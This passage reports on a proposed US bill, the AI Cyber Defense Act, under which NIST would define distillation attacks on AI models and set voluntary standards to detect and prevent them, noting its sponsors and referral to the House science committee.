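A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define a distillation attack and develop standards for detecting and preventing such attacks. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced it on 22 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that it went to the House science committee. The standards would be voluntary, so the bill would not make distillation illegal even if Congress passed it.
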